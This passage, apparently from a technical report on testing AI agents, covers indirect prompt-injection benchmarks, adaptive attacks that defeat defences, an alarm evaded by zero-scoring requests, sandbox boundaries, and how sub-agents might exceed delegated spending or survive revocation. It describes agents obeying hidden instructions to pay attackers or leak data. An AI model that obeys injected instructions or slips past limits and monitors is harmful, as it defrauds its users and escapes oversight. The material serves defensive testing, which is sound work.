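*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first large tests of indirect prompt injection. Each case combines an ordinary user request with tool data that contains an attacker's instruction. The benchmark pairs each of 17 user tools with each of 62 attacker tools, which gives 1,054 cases. Some attacks try to cause direct harm, and others try to steal private data and send it to the attacker.

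Zhan and colleagues tested 30 agents and highlight one based on GPT-4, which followed the attacker's instruction in 24% of cases. A stronger wording of the instruction nearly doubled that rate. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence about current agents, but later tests still use the same basic method.

*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) reports that models sometimes chose the attacker's tool without any hostile instruction, so its experiments added two unrelated tools to give the model other options. Testers can also run each case once without the hidden instruction. If the invoice agent changes a supplier's bank details in both runs, the hidden instruction wasn't the cause, though the unwanted change is still a problem for the company.

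AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) has agents carry out realistic tasks in an environment with untrusted data. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) explains that tests of this generation separate the user's task from the attacker's goal. For the invoice agent, one check would look for the correct payment in the ledger and another for a change to the supplier's bank details. An agent that does nothing resists every attack but fails the first check.

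*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* also describes two successors from 2025. Agent Security Bench covers more scenarios, kinds of attack and defences. WASP places hidden instructions in realistic web tasks and records partial progress as well as complete success. Partial progress matters because an agent may start to obey the attacker and then fail because it lacks the skill to finish, so the same attack could succeed if the company switched to a more capable model.

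Hostile text can reach an agent through web pages, tool results, tool descriptions and stored memories, according to the same 2026 paper. It can cause data leaks, unwanted tool calls, lasting changes in behaviour and biased choices. Biased choices are especially hard to catch with limits. If a hidden instruction causes the invoice agent to pay one supplier before another, every payment may still be genuine and within the $500 budget.

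### Attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks measures how well a defence handles those attacks, whereas an attacker can study the defence and look for one that works. Let *s*(*a*, *D*) be the success rate of attack *a* against defence *D*. A benchmark with a set of attacks *A* usually reports the average:

(1/|*A*|) Σ *s*(*a*, *D*), summed over the attacks in *A*

An attacker cares about the maximum of *s*(*a*, *D*) over every attack they can find, including ones outside *A*. Suppose a benchmark has ten hidden instructions, and a filter always stops nine of them but never the tenth. The average attack success rate on the benchmark is 10%, but an attacker who discovers the tenth instruction can use it every time and always succeed.

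*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) measured this effect on eight defences and two types of agent. One defence used a language model to check the tool data for attacks. Another put markers around the data to separate it from the user's instructions. Attacks designed for each defence succeeded more than 50% of the time, a higher rate than ordinary attacks achieved on undefended agents. A good score against ordinary attacks was therefore a poor guide to the protection these defences gave. The defences didn't necessarily make the agents weaker, because the adapted attacks were also stronger.

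Clever wording can't get an over-limit payment past a spending check written in code, but an attacker can stay under the limit. If the invoice agent has $500 left, an attacker could hide an instruction to pay $480 to the wrong account, and the check would correctly allow the payment. The limit caps the loss at $500 but doesn't prevent it, so the tester should also look for the most damaging sequence of actions that all the limits allow.

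The demonstration mentioned earlier shows the benefit and the drawback of a strict limit. Fernandez twice hid instructions in a weather tool's results, and both times the model obeyed and requested a transfer to the attacker. The gateway refused both requests. It then refused the user's own $50 transfer and, because this was the third refusal, blocked the agent for five minutes. The resource was in the restricted class, so any transfer would have failed even without an attack. The attacker got no money, but the two hidden instructions left the agent one refusal away from a complete shutdown.

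Fernandez also tested an attacker who knows the scoring formula and sends only requests that score zero. The gateway approved all 20 requests. He proposes an alarm that sounds if fewer than 10% of the last 40 decisions are refusals or referrals to a person, or if that share falls quickly. In the test, 70% of decisions on normal traffic were refusals or referrals, so the drop was obvious. But a well-behaved invoice agent might trigger them for only 1% of its actions, and the alarm would then sound almost constantly. The attacker's 20 requests only read public data, so the test doesn't show that this evasion would achieve anything harmful.

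The alarm's published detection rate also contains a boundary-value mistake. Fernandez calculates about a 95% chance of an alarm within 40 decisions if 5% of requests still lead to a refusal or referral. His calculation includes the case of exactly four refusals or referrals, but 4/40 is 10%, and the alarm fires only when the rate is below 10%. Counting only three or fewer gives about 86%.

### The boundary around the test

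An attack test also depends on its own limits holding. The invoice company's tester may assume that the test runtime can reach only a copy of the payment service. If someone left a real payment key in the runtime's configuration, a successful attack would move real money, and the tester might record the payment as a harmless result on the copy.

Each such assumption needs a negative test before any hostile text goes in. A script inside the test environment can try to connect to an outside machine that the tester controls, which should receive nothing. The tester can also present the test credentials to the real service, using a request that changes nothing, and expect a refusal. These checks have to run again after every configuration change.

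An agent with a browser or a command line may find a route that nobody thought to check. As with the payment gateway, it is safer to block all outside connections and then open the few the test needs. The tester should watch those connections from outside the environment, where the agent can't alter the records, and stop the run if any traffic goes to an unexpected address.

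## Can a sub-agent get more authority than its parent gave it?

The company's limits hold for the invoice agent and its sub-agents as a group only if the runtime applies them each time one agent hands work to another and tracks what the agents do together.

### The conditions on a delegation tree

The invoice agent and everything below it form a delegation tree, with the invoice agent as the root. Every other agent has exactly one recorded parent. For an agent *v*, let P(*v*) be the actions it may take, e(*v*) the clock time at which its authority ends, d(*v*) its depth, B(*v*) its spending limit and s(*v*) the money it has spent itself. For every parent *p* and child *c*, the company's limits require:

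1. P(*c*) ⊆ P(*p*): the child has no permission that its parent lacks.
2. e(*c*) ≤ e(*p*): the child's authority ends no later than its parent's.
3. d(*c*) = d(*p*) + 1 ≤ 2: the child is within the depth limit.

A fourth condition applies to every agent *v*:

4. Σ s(*u*) ≤ B(*v*), summed over *v* and all its descendants: a branch never spends more than the limit of the agent at its top.

The first condition is the subset rule that AgentRFC also uses. A runtime can check the first three conditions by comparing each child with its parent. If every child's permissions are a subset of its parent's, every descendant's permissions are a subset of the root's. The same reasoning works for expiry but not for money.

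### Two sub-agents with $300 each

Suppose the invoice agent has its full $500 and creates two sub-agents with a limit of $300 each. A pairwise check passes both because each $300 limit is below $500, but together the sub-agents can spend $600. This differs from the timing fault described earlier because the sub-agents could exceed the $500 limit even if they spent their money half an hour apart.

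The runtime can fix this in two ways. It can divide the invoice agent's $500 when it creates sub-agents, so that giving $300 to the first leaves only $200 for the second. Or it can let both keep a $300 limit but count every payment against the limits of the agent that makes it and each of its ancestors. If the first sub-agent then spends $300 and the second spends $200, any further payment fails because the invoice agent has reached its own $500 limit.

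Dividing the money works even if the branches can't communicate, but other branches can't use money that one branch doesn't need until that branch returns it. Charging the ancestors avoids this problem but requires every branch to reach the same counter. The tester has to know which method the runtime uses, because a runtime that divides the money should refuse to create the second $300 sub-agent, while one that charges the ancestors should create the sub-agent and refuse the payment.

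A parent can also spend money after it has delegated. If the invoice agent creates a sub-agent with a $400 limit and then spends $450 itself, a runtime with separate counters would let the sub-agent spend its $400 too, for a total of $850.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a related result for a layer of authorization checks called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). Each resource gets a damage score from 0 to 1, and each agent has a damage budget. The resources that agent *i* in a chain can still reach are

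BR(*i*) = {*r* ∈ R(*i*) : blast(*r*) ≤ β(*i*) − used(*i*)}

where R(*i*) is the set of resources it may use, β(*i*) is its budget and used(*i*) is the amount already consumed. The theorem is that BR(*i*) ⊆ BR(*i* − 1), so a sub-agent can never reach a resource that is out of its parent's reach. The proof needs used(*i*) ≥ used(*i* − 1), which means that anything the parent consumes after delegating must count against the child too.

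The theorem compares agents along one chain, so it would still hold if two siblings kept separate counts. By default, APC gives each child 70% of its parent's ceiling. If a runtime applied that rule to money with separate counts, two children of a parent with a $500 ceiling would get $350 each, or $700 in total. APC keeps its records per session, so its software may well use one count for all branches, but the proof doesn't establish this.

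### A test for each way out of the tree

The table gives one forbidden case for each way authority could leave the tree. As with the earlier tests, a similar permitted action should succeed shortly before each forbidden one.

| Way out | Forbidden case | Required refusal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening at a hop | A sub-agent that may only read and delegate asks for a child that may pay. | The runtime creates no child with the power to pay. | The child's recorded permissions, and a payment attempt that fails |
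| Forged or missing parent | A grant names a parent that isn't in the record or that never approved it. | The gateway rejects the grant before it considers the action. | A refusal code that concerns the parent |
| Reuse in another task | An agent presents September's valid grant while working on October's invoices. | The gateway rejects the grant because it belongs to another task. | Both task identifiers in the log, and no payment in the ledger |
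| Survival after revocation | The company withdraws the invoice agent's authority, and a grandchild then tries to pay. | The gateway refuses, although the grandchild's own grant hasn't expired. | The times of the withdrawal and the attempt, and the ledger |
| Agent outside the record | A process that the runtime didn't create asks to read an invoice. | The gateway refuses because the process has no grant. | A list of running processes, compared with the recorded tree |
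| Pooling between siblings | Two sub-agents try to spend $600 between them. | The runtime refuses whatever would take the total past $500. | The ledger total for the whole tree |

The first test has more than one correct result. Muruaga's gateway gives a child only the permissions that both its parent and its role allow, so it may create the child without permission to pay. Other systems reject the whole request. A test that requires an error message would fail a gateway that had safely removed the extra permission.

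When a delegation crosses between companies, it may be impossible to compare the sub-agent's permissions with its parent's. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, found no production-ready standard for tracing a delegation through several agents back to a person. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for permissions. If one company calls a permission "invoices.pay" and another calls it "accounts.write", a program can't tell whether the second is wider than the first. A gateway that fails closed would refuse the delegation, even though it may be harmless.

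An agent outside the record is hard to detect if it uses the same key as a legitimate one. According to Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys. With a shared key, the gateway would treat the unrecorded process as the invoice agent and apply no depth limit to it. The test therefore requires a separate credential for each agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that early proposals mostly agree that a system should preserve the delegation chain, narrow permissions at each hop, tie authority to a task and produce evidence for an audit. It cautions that this is a design intuition shared by a few sources, not a settled consensus.

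### Checking a grant against its parent

*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) contains a detailed proposal for the parent check. Like Bu's document, it is an individual Internet-Draft. Nelson's organisation, Authproof, offers a hosted service that implements the protocol.

In this design, the user signs a receipt that lists what an agent may do, what it must not do and when it may act. A sub-agent's receipt identifies its parent's receipt. Before a sub-agent acts, the verifier looks up the parent receipt and refuses the action if that receipt is missing or has an invalid signature. It also refuses if the chain of receipts is too long, if the sub-agent's time window extends beyond the parent's, or if the sub-agent's receipt allows an action the parent's does not or omits one of the parent's prohibitions.

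The draft's wording suggests several tests that a simple parent-and-child example would miss:

- **Three levels.** The verifier compares a receipt with its immediate parent but doesn't fully check the receipts above it. The tester needs a middle receipt that exceeds the root's authority and a grandchild that stays within the middle one. The grandchild should fail.
- **No approval from the parent.** The algorithm checks the parent's signature on the delegation only "when present". A receipt without that signature should fail.
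- **The exact depth limit.** One rule refuses to create a receipt at a depth equal to the maximum, while another refuses to verify one only if its depth is greater. If both rules use the number 3, they disagree about a receipt at depth 3.
- **A later expiry.** The receipt format calls the ends of the time window "notBefore" and "notAfter", but the parent check looks for "start" and "end". A programmer who copied both literally could end up comparing two missing values, which in some languages never triggers a refusal.

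Most of these failures return the same refusal code, so the tester should introduce one fault at a time. Otherwise, a refusal for excessive depth could hide a broken expiry check.

Nelson also requires a child to have strictly fewer permissions than its parent, whereas the first condition above allows them to be equal. If the invoice agent's only three actions are reading, paying and creating sub-agents, then an agent at depth 1 has at most two of them and an agent at depth 2 has at most one, so the agent at depth 2 could never both read an invoice and pay it. A test suite written for the looser rule would report a fault when the software was following its specification.

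Reuse of a receipt in another task needs its own test here. The replay check looks for a receipt that an agent presents more than once within a session, so it wouldn't catch the receipt's first use in a different session. APC's equivalent condition ties each action to a specific task, policy version and set of parameters.

### The confused deputy

Instead of using its own authority, a sub-agent could get another program to act for it. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it stored usage statistics. The system's billing records were in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The compiler had permission to change that file, though the user didn't, so it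 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy called a program with legitimate authority a confused deputy when someone without that authority induces the program to use it for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies the term to an AI agent that follows hostile instructions in the material it reads, since the agent is authorized but that use of its authority is not intended.

Suppose a sub-agent is only allowed to read invoices. It reads one that contains a hidden instruction and reports to the invoice agent that a supplier needs $480 today. The invoice agent, which is allowed to make payments, pays the supplier. All four conditions on the tree hold because the sub-agent never gained a permission, but it still caused a payment that it had no authority to make.

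Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by using the user's permissions for the user's file and its own permissions only for the statistics. Similarly, a payment request from a sub-agent could carry the sub-agent's own grant. The gateway would then refuse the request because the grant covers only reading.

This solution depends on the gateway knowing whose request it is. If the invoice agent reads the report and then asks to pay, the gateway receives an ordinary request from an agent that is allowed to pay. Nelson proposes that each action name the source of its instruction, so that a verifier can reject actions that come from untrusted sources. But the check runs only if both the receipt and the action contain this information, and something has to supply it correctly. A language model's decision can depend on everything it has read, so there may be no single source to name.

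MCP servers have the same problem on a smaller scale. Otsuka and colleagues explain that tools on one server share its permissions, so a request that seems minor could lead a tool to use permissions meant for a more sensitive job.

The company can test for a confused deputy by running the same task with two versions of the sub-agent's report, identical except that one also includes a payment request. The ledger should show the same payments in both cases. Like the earlier test for leaked prices, this takes many runs of each version.

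### What Bounded Agents blocks

Muruaga approaches the deputy problem by limiting combinations of actions. APC runs outside the model and allows an action only if it meets all six of these conditions:

| Condition | What must be true before the action |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a verified place in the chain. |
| Scope | The action is within the agent's permissions and budgets, and it doesn't complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions. |
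| Context | The action belongs to this task, under this version of the policy. |
| Approval | If the action's impact score is high, a person has approved exactly this action. |
| Evidence | The audit store is available to record the action. |
| Intent | The action fits the task that the user declared at the start. |

The forbidden combinations also help prevent sibling sub-agents from pooling their permissions. One sub-agent might read a supplier's confidential prices and another might send a message to a competitor, each within its permissions. Because APC keeps one history for the whole session, it can refuse the message once the prices have been read, as long as the policy lists that pair of actions. The siblings' requests must be checked one at a time, or both could pass before either is in the history.

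Muruaga tested the conditions in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight hops. APC gave the expected answer in all of them, permitting 23 and refusing 76. The scenarios include wider permissions, exhausted budgets, expired grants and an audit store that fails partway through. The published list of covered cases does not include revocation or siblings that pool their budgets. Muruaga wrote the software and the scenarios, so the scenarios may not test for problems he or she overlooked in the software.

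He then ran all 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent prompt-injection benchmark, both with the complete list of forbidden pairs and with one pair missing.

| Successful attacks | Without APC | Complete list | One pair missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stealing (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |
| All cases | 100% | 29.2% | 60.2% |

The test assumes that the model has already obeyed the attacker and checks only whether APC blocks the attacker's tool, so the 100% in the first column doesn't measure how often a model obeys an attacker. The test is a good way to check the limits separately from the model, but its figures aren't comparable with the 24% for the GPT-4 agent.

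Stealing data requires the agent to read something private and then send it out. APC can permit each step but forbid the combination. In the 308 cases of direct harm that remained, a single permitted action did the damage. APC has to let the invoice agent pay invoices, for example, and only the account number shows that a payment is going to a thief. Muruaga leaves checks on such details to other software. Narrowing a sub-agent's permissions doesn't help if its task needs the permission that the attacker wants to misuse.

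The 0% for data stealing also depends on the list of forbidden pairs. Removing one pair let through 39.9% of those attacks. A user's declared task can also override a forbidden pair if the task needs both actions. If the invoice agent's task is to read invoices and email suppliers about them, the system may have to permit the pair "read" and "send", and the theorem would then no longer cover leaks by that route.

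*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves more generally that checking permissions alone cannot prevent leaks when an agent is allowed to send to a destination that outsiders can observe. A monitor would also have to examine the content or quantity of what the agent sends. Attenuation can stop a sub-agent from gaining a new destination, but it cannot stop the leak described earlier, in which one supplier's prices end up in a note to another.

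A second set of tests, on AgentDojo, shows the same pattern. Muruaga inserted an attacker's tool call into 609 combinations of a user task and an attack. APC stopped every attempt to send data out. The attack success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destruction and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still worked, 14 used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The other four used a pair that was missing from the list.

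These restrictions also stopped some legitimate work. The share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points with simulated human approval and by 13.9 points without it.

### Fixed rules and judgements of intent

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, goes further in trying to judge what a sub-agent is for. His system, designed for US federal agencies, has a central service that must sign every delegation. Six of its seven properties depend on fixed rules:

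- A child's permissions are a subset of its parent's.
- Every policy that applied at the start still applies after each delegation.
- An auditor can trace any action back to the person who started the task.
- After a violation, the system limits how many more actions the branch can take.
- An agent can make only the software calls on its list.
- An agent can return only the types of output on its list.

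The seventh property is that each subtask preserves the user's original intent, and checking this requires judgement. The system first searches the subtask's description for suspicious words. A small language model then classifies whether the subtask contradicts the original goal. If the model classifies it as contradictory, but the description includes ordinary working terms such as "verify" or "calculate" and no suspicious words, the system overrides the model and lets the subtask continue.

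Patil's test set, DelegationBench, has 150 attack scenarios and 366 harmless ones. The full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

| Checks in use | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| List of calls | 130 of 150 (86.7%) | 0 of 366 |
| List of outputs | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 0 of 366 |
| Both lists | 150 of 150 (100%) | 0 of 366 |
| Intent, with the standard model | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 0 of 366 |
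| Both lists and intent | 150 of 150 (100%) | 0 of 366 |

The two lists catch every attack without the intent check, so the perfect score is no evidence that the system can judge intent. Patil reports among the DelegationBench results that extra training raised the intent check's detection rate to 88.3%. That rate can't come from the benchmark's 150 attacks, because no whole number of attacks out of 150 gives 88.3%. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same figure as the result of a separate test on 190 training examples. The intent check caught only three of 23 attacks that used carefully chosen wording.

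Patil acknowledges that he built each attack category so that at least one of his checks could catch it, which explains why his result is so much better than Muruaga's 60.4%. Every attack in DelegationBench involves a forbidden call or a forbidden type of output. The benchmark has no category for attacks such as a payment to the wrong account, which would use a permitted call and return a normal payment receipt. Patil accepts that such an attack would succeed if its description also sounded harmless.

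The output check has the same weakness as the policy engine with the mislabelled tool. In the benchmark, it compares only the outputs' labels, so confidential prices labelled "summary" would pass wherever summaries are allowed. Patil used a model checker on the six rule-based properties and found no violation in 2,744,789 states, which is evidence about the design but not about the software.

### Sub-tokens and cascading revocation

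Agent Governance Protocol's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A)*, a guide for developers, describes a simpler arrangement. A main agent holds a token with a list of actions and a spending limit, and gives each worker a narrower sub-token. In the guide's example, the main agent has a limit of $500,000 and one worker may approve payments of up to $50,000. The server checks the worker's token before every action. The guide reports no test results.

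The guide's spending check compares each payment with the worker's limit, and the guide mentions no running total. A worker could make 16 payments of $32,000, each below $50,000, and spend $512,000, more than the main agent's limit. Testers should try this with one worker and then with several.

In the sample code, the main agent's own software requests its first token and names the finance team as the issuer. The server must confirm that the finance team approved this, or any agent could start its own tree. The requests for sub-tokens also name the issuing agent but not its token. If the main agent holds one token for invoices and another for payroll, a tester should revoke the invoice token and check that only the invoice workers stop.

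Systems differ in what happens to the rest of the tree after a revocation.

| | When a parent loses its authority | When the verifier can't look up revocations |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Protocol | All descendants lose theirs immediately. | The guide gives no rule. |
| Nelson | Descendants lose theirs only if the revocation request says so. | An offline verifier skips the check, unless the receipt forbids this. |
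| Patil | All descendants lose theirs. | Agents could continue for a limited time on their last permission, and auditors would review their actions later. |

Nelson's optional rule lets a company remove one faulty agent without stopping the agents below it. But if someone forgets to request the wider revocation, the whole branch below it keeps working.

A sub-agent created during the revocation may also escape it. If the system marks agents as revoked one by one down the tree, a new child may appear after the system has passed that part of the tree. Nelson's parent check verifies the parent's signature but not whether the parent is still valid, so it wouldn't catch this child. In Agent Governance Protocol's example, the worker's error message is that its parent token has been revoked, which suggests that the server checks the parent's status.

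### Revoking a branch that is offline

A program can't act on a revocation it hasn't received, so the risk depends on which program is offline. If a sub-agent loses its connection but every payment still goes through a connected gateway, the gateway can refuse the sub-agent's next payment. The danger arises when the gateway can reach the payment service but not the list of revocations, because it could then approve a payment the sub-agent is no longer allowed to make.

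Such a gateway could refuse everything, which is safe but stops legitimate work. It could also rely on its last successful check for a limited time *L*. If the company revokes the authority at time *r* and the grant expires at time *e*, the branch can continue until at most

min(*e*, *r* + *L*)

plus any error in the clocks. Say the company revokes the invoice agent's authority at minute 20 of its hour. With *L* set to five minutes, the offline branch stops by minute 25, but with no such limit it could continue until minute 60. The possible loss also depends on how the runtime handles money. If it has set aside $200 for this branch, the branch can lose no more than $200. A shared counter is no help here, because an offline gateway can't reach it.

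Patil sets the time limit according to risk. Sensitive actions, including payments, need a fresh check every time. For moderately sensitive ones, agents check for revocations at regular intervals, so the most actions an agent can take after a revocation is the interval multiplied by its rate of actions. An agent that makes ten calls per minute and checks every two minutes could make up to 20 calls after a revocation. Patil also suggests letting agents use stored permissions when the central service is down. If that included payments, they could go through without a fresh check, so a tester should switch the service off and try to pay.

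Nelson recommends that revocations reach every active verifier within 60 seconds. A verifier that hasn't received a revocation within 300 seconds of its publication should become more cautious. But a disconnected verifier can't detect the publication, so it can't time the 300 seconds from it. It could instead count from its last successful contact with the revocation list. Nelson's simpler option for high-stakes grants is to let the issuer mark the receipt so that an offline verifier must always refuse it.

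The company can test these promises as follows.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Revoke one branch while everything is connected. | Its sub-agents can't pay, and the other branches can. |
| Create a sub-agent while revoking its parent. | No sub-agent in that branch can pay afterwards. |
| Disconnect the gateway from the list, revoke the authority, and keep trying to pay. | Payments stop within the time limit and stay within the branch's budget. |
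| Repeat this with a grant that requires an online check. | The gateway refuses the first payment. |
| Revoke the authority while a payment is in progress. | The ledger shows the payment once or not at all, and the budget record agrees. |
| Reconnect a branch that has stored up payments while offline. | The gateway refuses them all, whatever dates they carry. |

Nelson's draft requires the verifier to abort a payment in progress as soon as the revocation arrives. The verifier can do this only until the payment service accepts the payment. After that, the company has to ask for its money back.

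## Do data and limits survive a move to another implementation?

In the revocation tests, the company keeps the same runtime. If it moves the invoice agent to another vendor's runtime, the new runtime needs a record of what the agent has already spent, when its authority ends and which grants the company has withdrawn.

### What to copy and what to issue again

An agent's data is of several kinds, and some of it shouldn't be copied.

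| Item | What to do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent definition (instructions, model, list of tools) | Copy it. | The new runtime has a different tool under the same name. |
| Memory | Copy it, with a record of whose it is. | One user's memories become visible to another. |
| Unfinished tasks | Pause them, copy them, and compare them with the payment service's ledger. | The new runtime repeats a payment. |
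| Permissions and limits | Issue them again, minus whatever the agent has used. | The limit starts afresh. |
| Approvals | Ask again, unless the new runtime can verify that the approval covers exactly this action. | An old approval lets a different payment through. |
| Credentials | Issue new ones and revoke the old ones. | The old runtime can still pay. |
| Audit records | Copy them byte for byte. | Reformatting changes the hashes, which looks like tampering. |

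Credentials are the clearest case. If the company copies the payment key, both runtimes can pay, and the payment service can't tell them apart. *Autonomous Agent Interchange Format (AAIF)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a file format for moving agents without putting secrets in the file. (This is another individual Internet-Draft. Despite the initials, it doesn't come from the Agentic AI Foundation.) A tool's entry can only name where the runtime should look for the key, such as a password vault, and a runtime must reject any file that contains the key itself. But if both runtimes look in the same vault, they still get the same key. The company should give the new runtime its own key, revoke the old one, and check that the old runtime can no longer pay.

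A2A has a similar rule about credentials that an agent receives partway through a task. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent can't assume such a credential covers later messages in the same task, so it would be odd to let it cover a different runtime.

Unfinished tasks may not be available to export. According to the same guide, the default task store is in memory, so a restart deletes every task and can also delete registrations for progress notifications. A company that plans to move needs to store its tasks in a database first.

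### Four levels of success

A vendor could call any of these results "portable":

1. The file parses. The new runtime reads the export without an error.
2. The meaning survives. An authority that ends at 15:00 still ends at 15:00.
3. The agent behaves comparably. It pays the same invoices and leaves the same ones alone.
4. The restrictions still bind. The new runtime refuses whatever the old one would have refused.

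The first level is easy to reach. The smallest valid file in van Bussel's format contains only a format code, a name and a goal.

The second is harder because two runtimes can interpret the same words differently. Suppose the company requires a person's approval for "large payments". In van Bussel's format, a plain phrase like this is only a hint. One runtime might match it against keywords, and another might pass it to a language model. The draft therefore recommends a formal expression, such as "amount > 400", in a named expression language. A runtime that doesn't support that language must treat the condition as unsatisfied. This is sensible for a rule that sends work to another agent, but if the condition decides when to ask for approval, treating it as unsatisfied could mean that the runtime never requests approval.

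The fourth level doesn't follow from the third. An honest agent may go months without attempting a forbidden payment, and during that time a runtime with a working limit would behave the same as one with no limit.

### One definition on four runtimes

Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025), in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)*, measured how far behaviour changes when only the runtime does. Agent Spec, a format from Oracle, describes an agent's instructions, model, tools and workflows in a JSON file. An adapter translates the file for a particular framework, such as the one for LangGraph that LangChain's *Open Agent Spec* documents. (van Bussel reports finding no existing standard for portable agent definitions, but Agent Spec appears to be one.)

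Amini and colleagues ran the same agent definitions, with identical tools, on four runtimes. The scores below are percentages.

| Test and model | WayFlow | LangGraph | AutoGen | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, GPT-4.1 mini | 79.0 | 75.5 | 67.9 | 81.1 |
| Factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B | 79.2 | 77.6 | 54.9 | 82.3 |
| Database queries, GPT-4.1 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| Customer service, GPT-4.1, one attempt | 64.7 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
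| Customer service, GPT-4.1, four successes in four attempts | 43.0 | 51.8 | 52.6 | 38.6 |

Amini and colleagues conclude that their results confirm consistent behaviour across the runtimes, but only the database scores support that. With Llama, the best and worst runtimes were 27 points apart on 1,000 factual questions, where chance would explain only a few points. They attribute part of AutoGen's low score to its lack of support for one way of calling tools. They attribute the customer-service differences mainly to the instructions that each framework adds around the agent's own prompt. Those added instructions matter for any limit that exists only in the prompt, because after a move the model receives that limit alongside different instructions.

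Even runtimes with equal scores can succeed on different questions. WayFlow and AutoGen each answered 54.1% of the 1,534 database questions correctly, but in principle one could have been right and the other wrong on as many as 92% of them. A tester should compare the two runtimes question by question. Running the old runtime twice on the same questions shows how much disagreement is ordinary variation.

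The file may not contain everything the company relies on. AutoGen and CrewAI couldn't run Agent Spec's fixed workflows, so if a manager's approval were a step in one, the company would have to rebuild that step there, and a prompt instruction alone wouldn't be enough. Agent Spec's standard components don't yet include memory. Agent Spec also excludes executable code, so the new runtime supplies its own code for the payment tool, and any spending check inside the old tool doesn't carry over.

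None of these tests tried a forbidden action, so they provide no evidence about the fourth level.

### The invoice agent after $420

Suppose the company moves the invoice agent 50 minutes into its hour, when it has spent $420 and has $80 left. The old runtime's export includes these two fields:

`spending_limit: 500`
`remaining_budget: 80`

The new runtime recognises the first field but ignores the second, as a lot of software does with unrecognised fields. It starts a new spending counter at $0 and calculates the remaining budget as $500 − $0 = $500. The agent's total spending can now reach $420 + $500 = $920 under a $500 limit.

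This fault produces no error message. The file parsed, the new runtime has the right limit, and each runtime correctly enforces $500 for the payments it counts. Both logs could be complete, and the fault would still show up only when somebody adds the two runtimes' payments together.

A test with a dummy payment account catches it:

1. Spend $420 on the old runtime, then pause the agent and export it.
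2. Import the file into a new runtime that has never held this agent.
3. Request a payment of $80.01. The runtime should refuse it.
4. Request a payment of $80.00. It should succeed.
5. Request one more cent from each runtime. Both should refuse.
6. Check that the ledger shows exactly $500.

Step 3 detects the reset, and step 4 is the usual permitted payment. The tester should also try to pay after the original hour has ended, to check whether the clock restarted too.

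A runtime that doesn't recognize a restriction should refuse the import and name the field. It could also import the agent with payments switched off until a person enters the remaining amount. It shouldn't fill in a default, because the default for a limit is usually the full amount.

A runtime that doesn't recognise a field can't determine whether it is a restriction or a display colour, so the format has to mark the fields that a runtime mustn't ignore. Issuers of web certificates have long been able to mark an extension as critical, and software that doesn't recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate.

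van Bussel's format has something similar, a list of capabilities that the agent requires. A runtime must check the list before it accepts the agent. What it does about a missing capability depends on the safety level in the file.

| Safety level | Response to a missing capability |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Log a warning and continue without it |
| Standard | Import the agent with a warning and disable the dependent feature |
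| Strict | Reject the import |
| Regulated | Reject the import and record the failure in the audit log |

The two lower levels work for capabilities that let an agent do more. If a runtime can't stream, for example, the agent can manage without it. But human approval and audit logging are on the same list, and an agent that continues without those loses a restriction. At the standard level, the result depends on which feature the runtime treats as "dependent". Disabling payments would be safe, but disabling the approval step would let payments through without approval. Van Bussel also requires runtimes to enforce every constraint and treats silently dropping one as a violation, so the lower levels seem to conflict with the draft's principle.

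In this format, the file for a running agent records how many times the agent has gone round its work loop, and the new runtime must continue from that count. The file has no equivalent field for money, and van Bussel places billing and metering out of scope. The company could store the $80 as a general-purpose variable, but no runtime would have to treat it as a limit. The company could instead write "$500 in total" as a constraint, but a runtime could then enforce $500 from a fresh count and arguably have dropped nothing.

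The company can avoid the problem by issuing a new grant instead of copying the old one. A limit of $80 that expires at the original clock time needs no field for past spending, so even a runtime that supports only simple limits can enforce it.

### Why a round trip can pass

To test portability, testers commonly export an agent from runtime A, import it into runtime B, and then move it back to A the same way. They then export it from A again and compare that file with the first export. This catches many ordinary faults, such as B dropping the time zone from an expiry time.

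Comparing the first and last files won't reveal a missing field that both runtimes ignore. Suppose runtime A leaves $420 of past spending out of its exports and runtime B has no place for it. Neither file includes the $420, so the files match.

The test can pass in two other ways while B enforces nothing. B might store `remaining_budget: 80` as text without interpreting it and write it back unchanged. Or A might still have its original record of the agent. In van Bussel's format, an agent keeps the same identifier when it moves, and runtimes should use that identifier to detect duplicates. When the agent returns, A could match it to the old record and restore the $80 from its own database, whatever B had done.

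To prevent these false passes, the tester should change the remaining budget at B. After B has refused a payment of $80.01, the agent could pay $30 there and then return to a fresh installation of A, where it should have $50 left. A remaining budget of $80 would mean that the payment at B had not carried over to A, and $500 would mean that the count had reset. The tester can confirm the $50 balance by trying to pay $50.01, which A should refuse, and then $50.00, which it should accept.

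### Moving an agent in the middle of a task

van Bussel also describes how to move an agent while it is working. The old runtime pauses it and writes its state to a file, including the conversation, memory and unfinished tool calls. It issues a signed token that lasts at most 15 minutes. The new runtime checks the token and the file's checksum, loads the state and continues. Each part of this suggests a test.

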